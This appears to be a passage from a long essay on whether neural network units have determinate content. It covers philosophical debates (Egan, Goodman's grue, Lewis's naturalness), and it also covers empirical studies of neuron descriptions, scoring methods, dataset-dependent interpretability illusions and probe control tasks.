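The same applies to the cat-or-car unit. Someone building a search engine for pet photographs can count its response to cars as an error, while someone building a driveway alarm can count it as correct. If they agree about which pictures activate the unit and what its activation does, then on this view there is no further fact about the unit for them to disagree about.

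### Whether content does explanatory work

Egan's position requires that scientists can identify internal states, or vehicles, without first deciding what they represent. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that they can. Neuroscientists usually find a vehicle by looking for a signal that correlates with something they already take to be its content. They then revise both together, and may start with one cell's firing rate and end with a circuit of many cells. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they choose a property and train a probe to find it, and they often judge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by whether its latents make sense to them. If Mace and Roskies are right, anyone who holds that interests determine what a unit represents may also have to accept that interests determine what counts as a unit.

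Egan answers arguments of this kind by saying that content can guide the search for a mechanism without being part of the finished explanation. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she accepts that scientists start from an ability they describe in terms of representation, but denies that they must explain it in the same terms.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that even if we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, the argument does not show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. The way a mechanism works, and the system and environment it works in, make some contents more plausible than others.

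Heemskerk tries to show this with Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, half for its shape, such as the hairline and the height of the eyes, and half for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. A cell's response was close to the dot product of these numbers with the cell's own list of 50 numbers. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds computed a dot product. Egan's account requires telling the two kinds apart by the function they compute. Heemskerk concludes that the scientists could not have done this and had to use the cells' content.

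Egan could reply that two cells with different lists compute different functions, or that the theory proper already includes the cells' correlations with shape and appearance. Heemskerk answers the first reply by arguing that no mathematical principle determines the numbers on a cell's list, which come from the aspects of a face that the cell responds to. Heemskerk answers the second by arguing that there are too many correlations. For example, faces usually come with hands, but hands play no part in recognizing a face.

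Heemskerk narrows the candidates by appealing to what the system can detect and what its later stages can use. Imagine a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to neurons that respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. A scientist could tell green from blue by recording from the first neuron, but the rest of the brain could not use the difference.

We can apply this limit to the cat-or-car unit. Suppose later layers use its activation a only through

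a − max(0, a − 0.4)

which equals a up to 0.4 and stays at 0.4 above that. A clear cat, a car front and a cat on a car bonnet then all give 0.4. A researcher who saw the original activation of 1.4 could work out that both were present, but these later layers could not. This counts against the content *cat and car together*, and the researcher's convenience has nothing to do with it. The limit does not help to decide between *cat* and *cat-shaped thing*, however, because a realistic toy cat produces the same number as a cat.

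Heemskerk accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. He concedes that "face" is a gloss even in this study, because Chang and Tsao defined the measurements of shape but never precisely defined "face". They could reconstruct faces from the activity of about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes their activity in the same way. The reply is therefore strongest for contents such as *a certain combination of hairline and eye height*, and weakest for the everyday words that researchers usually use to label a unit.

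### What makes a set one thing

If inputs formed a single kind independently of anyone's interests, the content of a unit that responded to all of them might not depend on interests either. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows how hard it is to say what makes a kind single. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives this definition, where t is some future time:

x is grue = x is examined before t and green, or x is not so examined and blue

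Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses differ about emeralds first examined after t.

The objection that "grue" is a disjunction that mentions a time depends on treating "green" and "blue" as basic words. Suppose a language instead has as basic words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green. Its speakers would have to define "green" as examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen.

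The structure of a network can exclude some contents of this kind. Heemskerk borrows Neander's point that a detector for grue would need a green detector, a blue detector and a clock. An image classifier has no input that records whether a researcher has tested a picture, so it could not respond to *tested and a cat, or untested and a car*. But the cat-or-car unit receives both a cat score and a car score, so this argument does not exclude *cat or car*.

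Goodman's own solution was to prefer what he called entrenched words, those that people have often used successfully in past predictions. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", and "cat" is better entrenched than "cat or car". This explains the researchers' preference but ties it to the history of human language. If a network discovered a chemical structure that nobody had named, that property would have no such history.

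Wittgenstein's point about games holds even when every member of a set resembles every other. Among pictures of a cat on a car, a car in snow, and a cat in snow, any two have something in common, but nothing is common to all three. Goodman called this difficulty "imperfect community". It affects any method that groups inputs by pairwise similarity, because the inputs in a tight cluster may have no one property in common.

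David Lewis wanted to distinguish between properties in a way that did not depend on anyone's language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis held that for any set of actual or possible things there is a property that exactly those things have. Cats and cars therefore share a property, but so do any twenty inputs. The important question is whether the property is *natural*, meaning roughly that things resemble each other by sharing it. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne illustrate Lewis's ranking with negative charge, which comes out far more natural than the disjunctive property of having negative charge or belonging to a spoon.

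Lewis suggested that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, such as those of fundamental physics. This counts against "cat or car", but "cat" alone would have an enormously long definition. A V shape has a much shorter one, so Cammarata's description of unit 55 might rank as more natural for a reason that has little to do with the network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* adds that the ranking may depend on which logical connectives one allows. For example, "cat OR car" uses one connective, but if only AND and NOT are allowed, it becomes "NOT (NOT cat AND NOT car)", which uses four.

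In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity cannot explain what makes a category coherent, because any two things are alike in endlessly many ways. For example, plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and also less than 10,001. They proposed that a category is coherent when people have a theory that explains why its members belong together. Someone who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed may count as drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, even though few people's idea of drunkenness includes jumping into pools.

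Cats and cars can form a coherent set in this sense. For the owner of a driveway alarm, they are the things that should set it off. Whether this supports the sixth view depends on where the theory comes from. If the researcher supplies it, the set's coherence depends on the researcher. But if it comes from how later layers use the unit, as on the fourth view, the coherence does not depend on anyone's interests.

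### The shortest description depends on the language

A researcher might hope to avoid these problems by counting bits. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest description of x in language A. If A and B are both general programming languages, the invariance theorem, which dates from the 1960s, says that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is simple. Any description in B becomes a description in A if one puts a translator in front of it, and the translator has the same length every time.

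The value of c may hardly matter for a description of millions of bits, but it can matter more than anything else for a short label. Choosing one of the 1,105 labels that Mu and Andreas used takes about 10 bits, and choosing one of their three connectives takes 1.6, so "cat OR car" takes about 22. Suppose that a new word, "carcat", meaning anything that is a cat or a car, replaces "cat" in the vocabulary, and that no picture shows both a cat and a car.

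| Set of pictures | Vocabulary with "cat" and "car" | Vocabulary with "carcat" and "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | cat: 10 bits | carcat AND NOT car: 22 bits |
| Cats and cars | cat OR car: 22 bits | carcat: 10 bits |

With the new word, the disjunction is a single term and "cat" is a compound. A translator between the vocabularies has to include a definition of about 22 bits, longer than either label.

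The activations can still fit one set of pictures better than the other. Suppose the collection has 1,000 pictures, and the unit activated for 90 of 100 cat pictures, 70 of 80 car pictures and 10 others. An exact record of the activations consists of a description and a list of its exceptions. "Cat" has 90 exceptions, which take about 432 bits to list, while "cat or car" has 30, which take about 191. With the labels added, the totals are 442 bits for cats and 213 for cats and cars in the first vocabulary, and 454 and 201 in the second. The record based on cats and cars is much shorter in both vocabularies, but the content it gives the unit is disjunctive in the first and simple in the second.

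One could also choose a vocabulary for the whole network instead of for one unit. Defining "carcat" takes 22 bits once and shortens each description that uses it by 12 bits, so the word reduces the total length if two or more descriptions need it. This gives a reason to coin words for groupings that recur throughout a network. The method still starts from somebody's vocabulary, however, and because the theorem limits only the difference in length, two languages could describe a network almost equally briefly with quite different words. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description.

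### Whether relations among units fix content

Another objection to the sixth view is that a unit's relations to other units might determine its content. Similarly, a word in an unknown language could mean anything on its own, but its relations to all the other words might leave only one possible meaning. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this idea on small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

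Each classifier had ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig scrambled their order and tried to recover it from their input weights alone. The first step was to measure how closely each neuron's list of weights pointed in the same direction as every other neuron's, which gives a table of 100 similarities. Averaging the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order gave a reference table R. For each of ten test networks, the method then tried all 3,628,800 orders of the neurons and kept the one whose table T minimized

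√ Σᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)²

In a second method, Lässig trained another network to identify a neuron's digit from the similarities, using 800 classifiers for training and 200 for testing. Some of the classifiers had been trained with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the hidden neurons at each training step. Random guessing would identify the correct digit 10% of the time.

| How the classifier trained | Matching with the reference | Trained decoder |
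|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Without dropout | 38% | 25% |
| Not at all | 12% | 10% |

The relations clearly carry information about which neuron is which. The decoder did much worse when it was given only a neuron's similarities to the others, without the similarities among those others. Matching with only two neurons was no better than chance, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A. Matching improved steadily as Lässig added neurons, and it worked well between networks with different hidden layers.

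A critic could say that the matching procedure is itself an outside interpreter. Lässig replies that it discovers structure already in the networks, unlike a file format, which imposes a meaning by convention. This is a good reply about the structure, but the names of the digits came from the five reference networks. If somebody had labelled every reference neuron for 4 as "seven", the procedure would have matched the same neurons and output "seven". The relations show that two neurons have the same place in two networks, but something else has to determine what a neuron in that place represents.

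The experiment also had only ten answers to choose from. It could not distinguish *the digit 4* from *the shape people write for 4* or the pixels that shape produces, because the same neuron with the same relations would fit all three. Egan argues more generally that a set of internal states is likely to share its structure with many different external things. Lässig acknowledges that the measurements assume a known context, including the dataset and the kind of content to look for. Relations may supply some of that context, since a decoder could tell from a dropout network's weights whether the network had trained on digits or pictures of clothing 99.8% of the time. But that decoder, too, chose between options the experimenter supplied.

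A hidden unit such as the cat-or-car neuron raises a further difficulty, because no label in the training data specifies what it is for, and another network may have no corresponding neuron. Another difficulty is that the classifiers without dropout recognized digits about as accurately as those with it, although the relations among their neurons identified far fewer of them. Either relations fix content, and neurons with much less definite contents can support about equally accurate classification, or something besides these similarities helps to fix content.

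### Better and worse descriptions

On the sixth view, descriptions can still be tested in the ordinary way. "Dog" is a bad description of the cat-or-car unit for nearly any purpose, because it wrongly predicts that the unit will activate for a dog in daylight and not for a clearly visible cat. "Cat" predicts activation well in a collection of pet photographs but badly in a car park. "Cat or car" predicts well in both, but it takes something closer to the equation to predict that a cat on a car's bonnet will activate the unit far more than a cat or a car alone.

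The most useful description of a unit for control can differ from the most useful one for prediction. For someone who wants to stop a classifier from labeling foxes as cats, "raises the score for *cat*" may be more useful than an exact account of which pictures activate the unit. They can check this by lowering the unit's activation and seeing whether the classifier stops making the mistake. Their purpose determines which result they care about but doesn't affect how the test comes out.

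Orlandi presses Egan to explain why some descriptions succeed. A realist can answer that a description works because the unit really has the content described. Egan can reply that the correlations and causes in the theory proper already explain the success. Both expect the same activations and the same effects from changing them, so a researcher can use the tests to choose a description without first deciding who is right.

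## How many units resist a single description, and how the answer depends on sample and threshold

Researchers can also count how many units have a good short description by testing descriptions of them. Published counts for neurons in language models range from almost none to nearly all. The studies used different models, tools and standards for what a description has to cover.

### Three counts

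Bricken and colleagues produced the most pessimistic figure by hand. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored neurons and autoencoder latents from their one-layer model without knowing which were which. A unit scored higher if Jermyn had a confident, specific explanation that fit both the inputs and the unit's effect on the next token. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis. The median latent scored 12.

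Many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to only one if you look just at their strongest activations. The team therefore divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. The work was slow, so the scores cover only 412 intervals from 162 units.

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some sample text, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the average was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024).

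Cammarata, who started that project, now says it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". That is about 5,200 neurons, too many to be the share that scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts that share at about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%.

Cammarata's optimistic estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% combine two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

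| | One-layer model, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | neurons | neurons | poles |
| Judge | one researcher, blinded | GPT-4 | Goodfire's audits |
| Activations considered | the whole range | the strongest, plus random text | depends on a cut-off for weak ones |
| Requirement | a specific account of inputs and effects | accurate predictions of activations | one main job, with related offshoots allowed |
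| Result | median of 0 out of 14 | 1.7% by the most generous measure | about 90% |

### Models, tools and criteria

Newer models may seem easier to read than older image classifiers partly because of architecture, which can matter, as Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1 showed, and partly because neurons may be a poor choice of unit in the older models. Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that in networks like AlexNet, the directions along which activations vary most were significantly more interpretable than neurons.

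For language models, however, there is little evidence that neurons in newer models are easier to describe. PRISM used the same procedure on GPT-2 XL and the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and described the neurons in GPT-2 XL better. OpenAI reported that its technique worked poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) notes that most of the 1,000 best-described neurons in GPT-2 XL were in the first few layers.

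OpenAI found that scores rose when more capable models wrote the descriptions, and also when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its descriptions. Some neurons therefore failed in 2023 because GPT-4 described them badly. But descriptions written by people also scored low on average, so a weak describer can't be the whole explanation.

The criteria also changed, including what researchers count. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) points out that many earlier analyses assumed that only positive values carry a signal, which is correct for ReLU neurons but not for those in newer designs. If a gated neuron does one job when its value is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative, researchers can count it as two clean poles or as one neuron with two jobs. If 90% of poles had one job each and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would be clean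 in 81% of neurons. The share of neurons with the same job at both poles could be far lower. Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects, but it makes the 90% figure hard to compare with a count of neurons.

The allowance for offshoots may matter more. Cammarata could count a neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" as having one main job, while a rater who wanted one specific explanation might give it a low score. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing", such as whether related idioms in two languages do, and included a number mainly because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

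Applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2 XL and the 2023 methods to Qwen3-32B would separate these causes. If 90% of poles in GPT-2 XL also had one main job under the newer methods, the tools and criteria would explain most of the rise. If far fewer did, the rise would probably be due to differences between the models.

### One unit on four datasets

All of these counts depend on the text that researchers run through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. For each sentence, the team recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a special token, which researchers often use to represent the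 whole sentence. They called each of these numbers a neuron and listed the sentences in each collection that gave it the highest values.

On Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates, such as the day in 2006 when a football club announced talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear answer and had no reason to doubt it.

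The team checked how common this was. They took lists of the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and mixed them with lists of ten random sentences. Two people judged each list, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists, compared with 14% of the random ones. This suggests that most of the patterns were real, but they changed with the collection. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

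Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. The four collections occupy different regions of its activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences that lie close together tend to have similar topics. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often close together, so they share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it.

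Unusual sentences also filled many of the lists. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the rest took up 48% of all top-ten places. The effect persisted when the researchers left these questions out. A last cause was differences between annotators, one of whom reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

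Some neurons tracked something more general. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often common tokens occurred in each. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a trend, with the token becoming steadily more common or steadily rarer across the five groups. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, but most trends in one collection did not hold in all the others.

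Shone and Dunlap cite this result as one reason researchers moved away from neurons. It is weaker evidence against the neurons Cammarata counted, because each of BERT's 768 numbers combines the contributions of many neurons. Arora and colleagues needed circuits about a hundred times larger when they used numbers of this kind instead of neurons. But the warning about method applies to any unit.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes one way to guard against the problem. The researchers studied neurons that predict a particular next token, which they expected to behave consistently whatever the context. They took each neuron's top examples from at least two of the many smaller datasets in their collection, but they accept that a neuron's strongest activations could still all come from one kind of text.

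### How to score a description

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a system that used language models to write descriptions for millions of autoencoder latents. People could not check that many, so language models usually check the descriptions too, in one of three ways.

1. Simulation: a model reads the description and predicts the unit's activation on each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values.
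2. Detection: a model reads the description and judges whether the unit activates somewhere in a passage.
3. Generation: a model writes new passages that fit the description, and researchers check whether they activate the unit.

A description of a unit can cover too much or too little. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a collection of text contains 60 cases of "don't stop", 40 of "won't stop" and 300 other uses of "stop". Precision is the share of the cases covered by a description in which the unit activates, and recall is the share of the unit's activations that the description covers. Describing the unit as activating on every "stop" gives 25% precision and 100% recall, while describing it as activating only on "stop" after "don't" gives 100% precision and 60% recall.

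| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Generation can't show what is wrong with the second description, because a model that reads it will write sentences with "don't stop", all of which activate the unit. Simulation, as EleutherAI notes, is biased toward recall, so the first description tends to pass.

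Huang and colleagues show how badly simulation can miss a false positive. If a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001", half of the description is wrong. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five containing top activations and five drawn at random, so the mistake usually shows up only if "2001" occurs in a random excerpt. Otherwise, the description would get a perfect score. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

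They therefore looked for errors in 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences, to test whether they activated the neuron. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

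These were meant to be the best descriptions. Within the group, though, descriptions that OpenAI's method scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). The descriptions still carried information, since their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had aimed to describe only a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the activations that the descriptions missed may therefore have been weak.

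In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the network used the neurons as described. They took groups of neurons whose descriptions concerned numbers, verbs, times or places, and replaced their activations on one prompt with their activations on another. For example, a model might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the chosen neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

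On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their descriptions altered the answer about as often as changing neurons chosen at random. Descriptions of number neurons worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked much better still, so neurons with the right effects existed, but the descriptions had failed to identify them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. That alone is weak evidence against a neuron's description, since several neurons may have the same effect.

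### The tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Tigges and colleagues used agents that could run experiments to write their descriptions, and tested the descriptions in more ways. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts, and one shared expert processes every token.

They first asked how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. Prediction loss rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.00 would have risen to 2.058, and the probability the model gave to the correct next token would typically have fallen by about 6%.

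A small average increase can still include large failures on a few tokens. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token a probability about 330 times lower. So the result shows that weak activations matter little for most text, but they may still matter for some of it.

The descriptions' 95% accuracy in the detection test came from comparisons with random text, which the judge model can usually reject without using the details of a description. For the unit that activates on "don't stop", even the wrong description "stop" would score well, since few random passages contain the word. Testing that description on passages with "please stop" would reveal the mistake.

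An accurate judge can also produce many false alarms when activations are rare. Suppose a neuron activates in one passage in a thousand, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would actually activate the neuron.

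The simulation test is more demanding than OpenAI's because it measures whether errors in the predicted activations affect the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, of which 0.008 was recoverable, the predicted values would reverse about 0.006. The result is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what matters about strong activations.

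The descriptions also do very well in the generation test, but that test mainly measures precision. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, describing only the one that activates it more strongly is enough to pass.

### Whether weak activations count

Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are also most precise in those ranges. If a unit represents what the network uses it for, this is a reason to give weak activations little weight.

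The experiment that set 92.2% of activations to zero supports this only indirectly, because it defines "weak" relative to other neurons on the same token, whereas a percentile is relative to the same neuron's activations on other tokens. A neuron that never exceeds 0.5 could be at its own 99th percentile and still be set to zero because 320 others were higher. A direct test would set to zero only the activations that are weak for each neuron.

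A percentile threshold also selects different examples than a threshold set as a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation, the scale Bricken and colleagues used. Suppose a neuron exceeds half its maximum on 200 tokens out of a million. The top 3% contains 30,000 tokens, nearly all in the lower half of the neuron's range. A rater who sampled evenly from those tokens would mostly see activations from Bricken and colleagues' lower intervals, while one who sampled evenly across the range would take about half the examples from the 200 strongest tokens. Cammarata considers the choice between the two scales open and leans against imposing one standard on all neurons.

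According to Cammarata, looking at weaker activations mostly adds related things. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One could say that the second neuron represents the Titanic and responds a little to similar topics, or that it represents voyages of that era, with the Titanic as the clearest case. Either way, the neuron would count as having a single description, although the two descriptions differ on what it represents.

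Bricken and colleagues found that even their latents matched their descriptions less well at low activations, and suggested that a latent's direction might be slightly off from the one they wanted. If so, the mismatch comes from an error in choosing the unit. For a neuron, which researchers don't choose, weak activations could be interference, or a response that training kept because it helped. No threshold can distinguish these possibilities, so a researcher has to test whether later layers respond to the weak activations, or whether removing them makes the model worse on the inputs where they occur.

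### Other models and other text

Tigges and colleagues report sparsity figures for only one model. In the follow-up on 23 open models, inneratom-ai held the rise in loss at the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed also rose with model size in the other three families of dense models, though in Granite only from 121,000 to 170,000.

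These numbers mean that a researcher has more activations to read on every token of a larger model, but they don't show that any neuron resists a single description.

The follow-up also found that the share of neurons kept in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 7.8%, depends on what one counts. The same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons if the shared expert is included. 12% are enough if one ranks all the active neurons together.

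Neurons in experts raise a sampling problem similar to the one in BERT. They look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

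testingthewaters objects that the choice of text sets the difficulty of the whole exercise. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody has seen, so descriptions that work on familiar text may fail where they are most needed. The post suggests testing them on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause strange behavior, on system prompts, and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should help someone predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt would.

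### What would settle the count

inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the 90% claim. To settle much, such a study would have to fix its thresholds before anyone sees the results, and preferably report the share of poles with one main job at several of them, such as the top 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10% of activations. If the share stayed near 90% throughout, the dispute about weak activations would hardly affect the count. If it fell steeply, people could agree on the numbers and still disagree about how many units have a single content.

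As with the retrained InceptionV1, the raters should be blind to the model, and some of their lists should secretly combine the inputs of two neurons, to show how often raters accept a mixture as one job with offshoots. Several people should rate each list, because the BERT annotators differed from each other by much more than the likely sampling error. If the true share were 90%, an estimate from 400 randomly chosen poles would usually fall within three percentage points of that.

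Descriptions should be tested on hard negatives, which are inputs that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the unit. For the Colorado neuron, these could be passages about Utah or about skiing in the Alps. If detection stayed near 95% on such passages, Tigges and colleagues would have much stronger evidence that their descriptions are precise. A sharp fall would suggest that many descriptions capture only a topic.

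Rare inputs are the hardest to cover. A kind of sentence that occurs once in a million has about a 15% chance of appearing in a collection the size of the Quora one. A larger collection would contain it, but it may never reach the top of a list dominated by more common inputs. Researchers therefore have to search for inputs that activate a unit but don't fit its description, as Huang and colleagues did, and include the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. A neuron that passed every other test could still respond to something unrelated in such text.

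## Whether the methods would report the same where there is nothing to find

Passing a test is weak evidence for a description if almost any description would pass. To see how far a method's results can be trusted, researchers can apply it to cases where they know there is nothing to find: random labels, random directions, and untrained networks.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

Suppose a researcher suspects that a layer represents *cat or car*. They label each picture "yes" if it shows either and "no" otherwise, then train a linear probe to predict the label from the layer's activations. Training searches for a direction along which every "yes" picture has a positive value and every "no" picture a negative one. If training finds one, that direction is a unit like any other, and its activating set is cats and cars.

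In a layer with many dimensions, such a direction often exists even for meaningless labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position, meaning that no flat surface through the origin contains d of them. A probe without a bias term can then fit

C(n, d) = 2 Σₖ (n − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

of the 2ⁿ possible ways of labeling the points. For three points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labelings.

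The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Any labeling of n points that the probe can fit can be extended to a new point, because the new point falls on one side of the dividing surface or the other. If a surface that fits the labeling can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both labels work. This happens for C(n, d − 1) labelings, which gives C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

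The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. In that many dimensions, a linear probe can fit every labeling of 4,096 points and exactly half of the labelings of 8,192. The share drops abruptly, from about 98% for 8,000 points to about 1% for 8,400. A probe with that many dimensions that perfectly sorts 4,000 training pictures into "cat or car" and "neither" could therefore have fit them just as well if the labels had been assigned at random.

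Testing the probe on pictures held out of training rules out this kind of success. If the labels came from coin tosses, the probe will be right about half the time on those pictures, however well it fit the ones it was trained on.

A gerrymandered label can generalize to new inputs if it depends on something that recurs in them. Suppose linear probes can read 1,000 scores from a layer, one for each kind of object, and each score is near 1 when the object is present and near 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin for each kind would pick out a set of about 500. Adding up the scores for that set and subtracting 0.5 gives a linear probe that is positive when a photograph shows anything in the set. The probe works on new photographs because they show the same kinds of object. There are 2^1000 such sets, and nobody would say that the network represents them all. Small errors in the scores would add up over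 500 terms, but a probe for a pair such as "cat or car" would add only two scores.

A more informative test is to hold out a whole kind of input. The researcher trains a probe to tell cats from other things, with no cars in the training pictures, then tries it on cars. If the probe responds much more to cars than to other kinds left out of training, cats and cars probably share something that is easy to read from the layer. If it does not, they may still share something, because the probe could have relied on features specific to cats.

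### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself, using arbitrary labels that generalize. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because words recur, a probe can get these labels right in new sentences if it recognizes the word and remembers its label.

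They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control for that task randomly assigned each vocabulary word to depend on itself, on the first word of the sentence or on the last.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
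| Part of speech | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

All three part-of-speech probes did equally well on the real labels, but the largest could have done so mostly by memorizing words. The probe in the last row did slightly better on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones.

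Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have had the advantage only because word identity is easier to decode from it.

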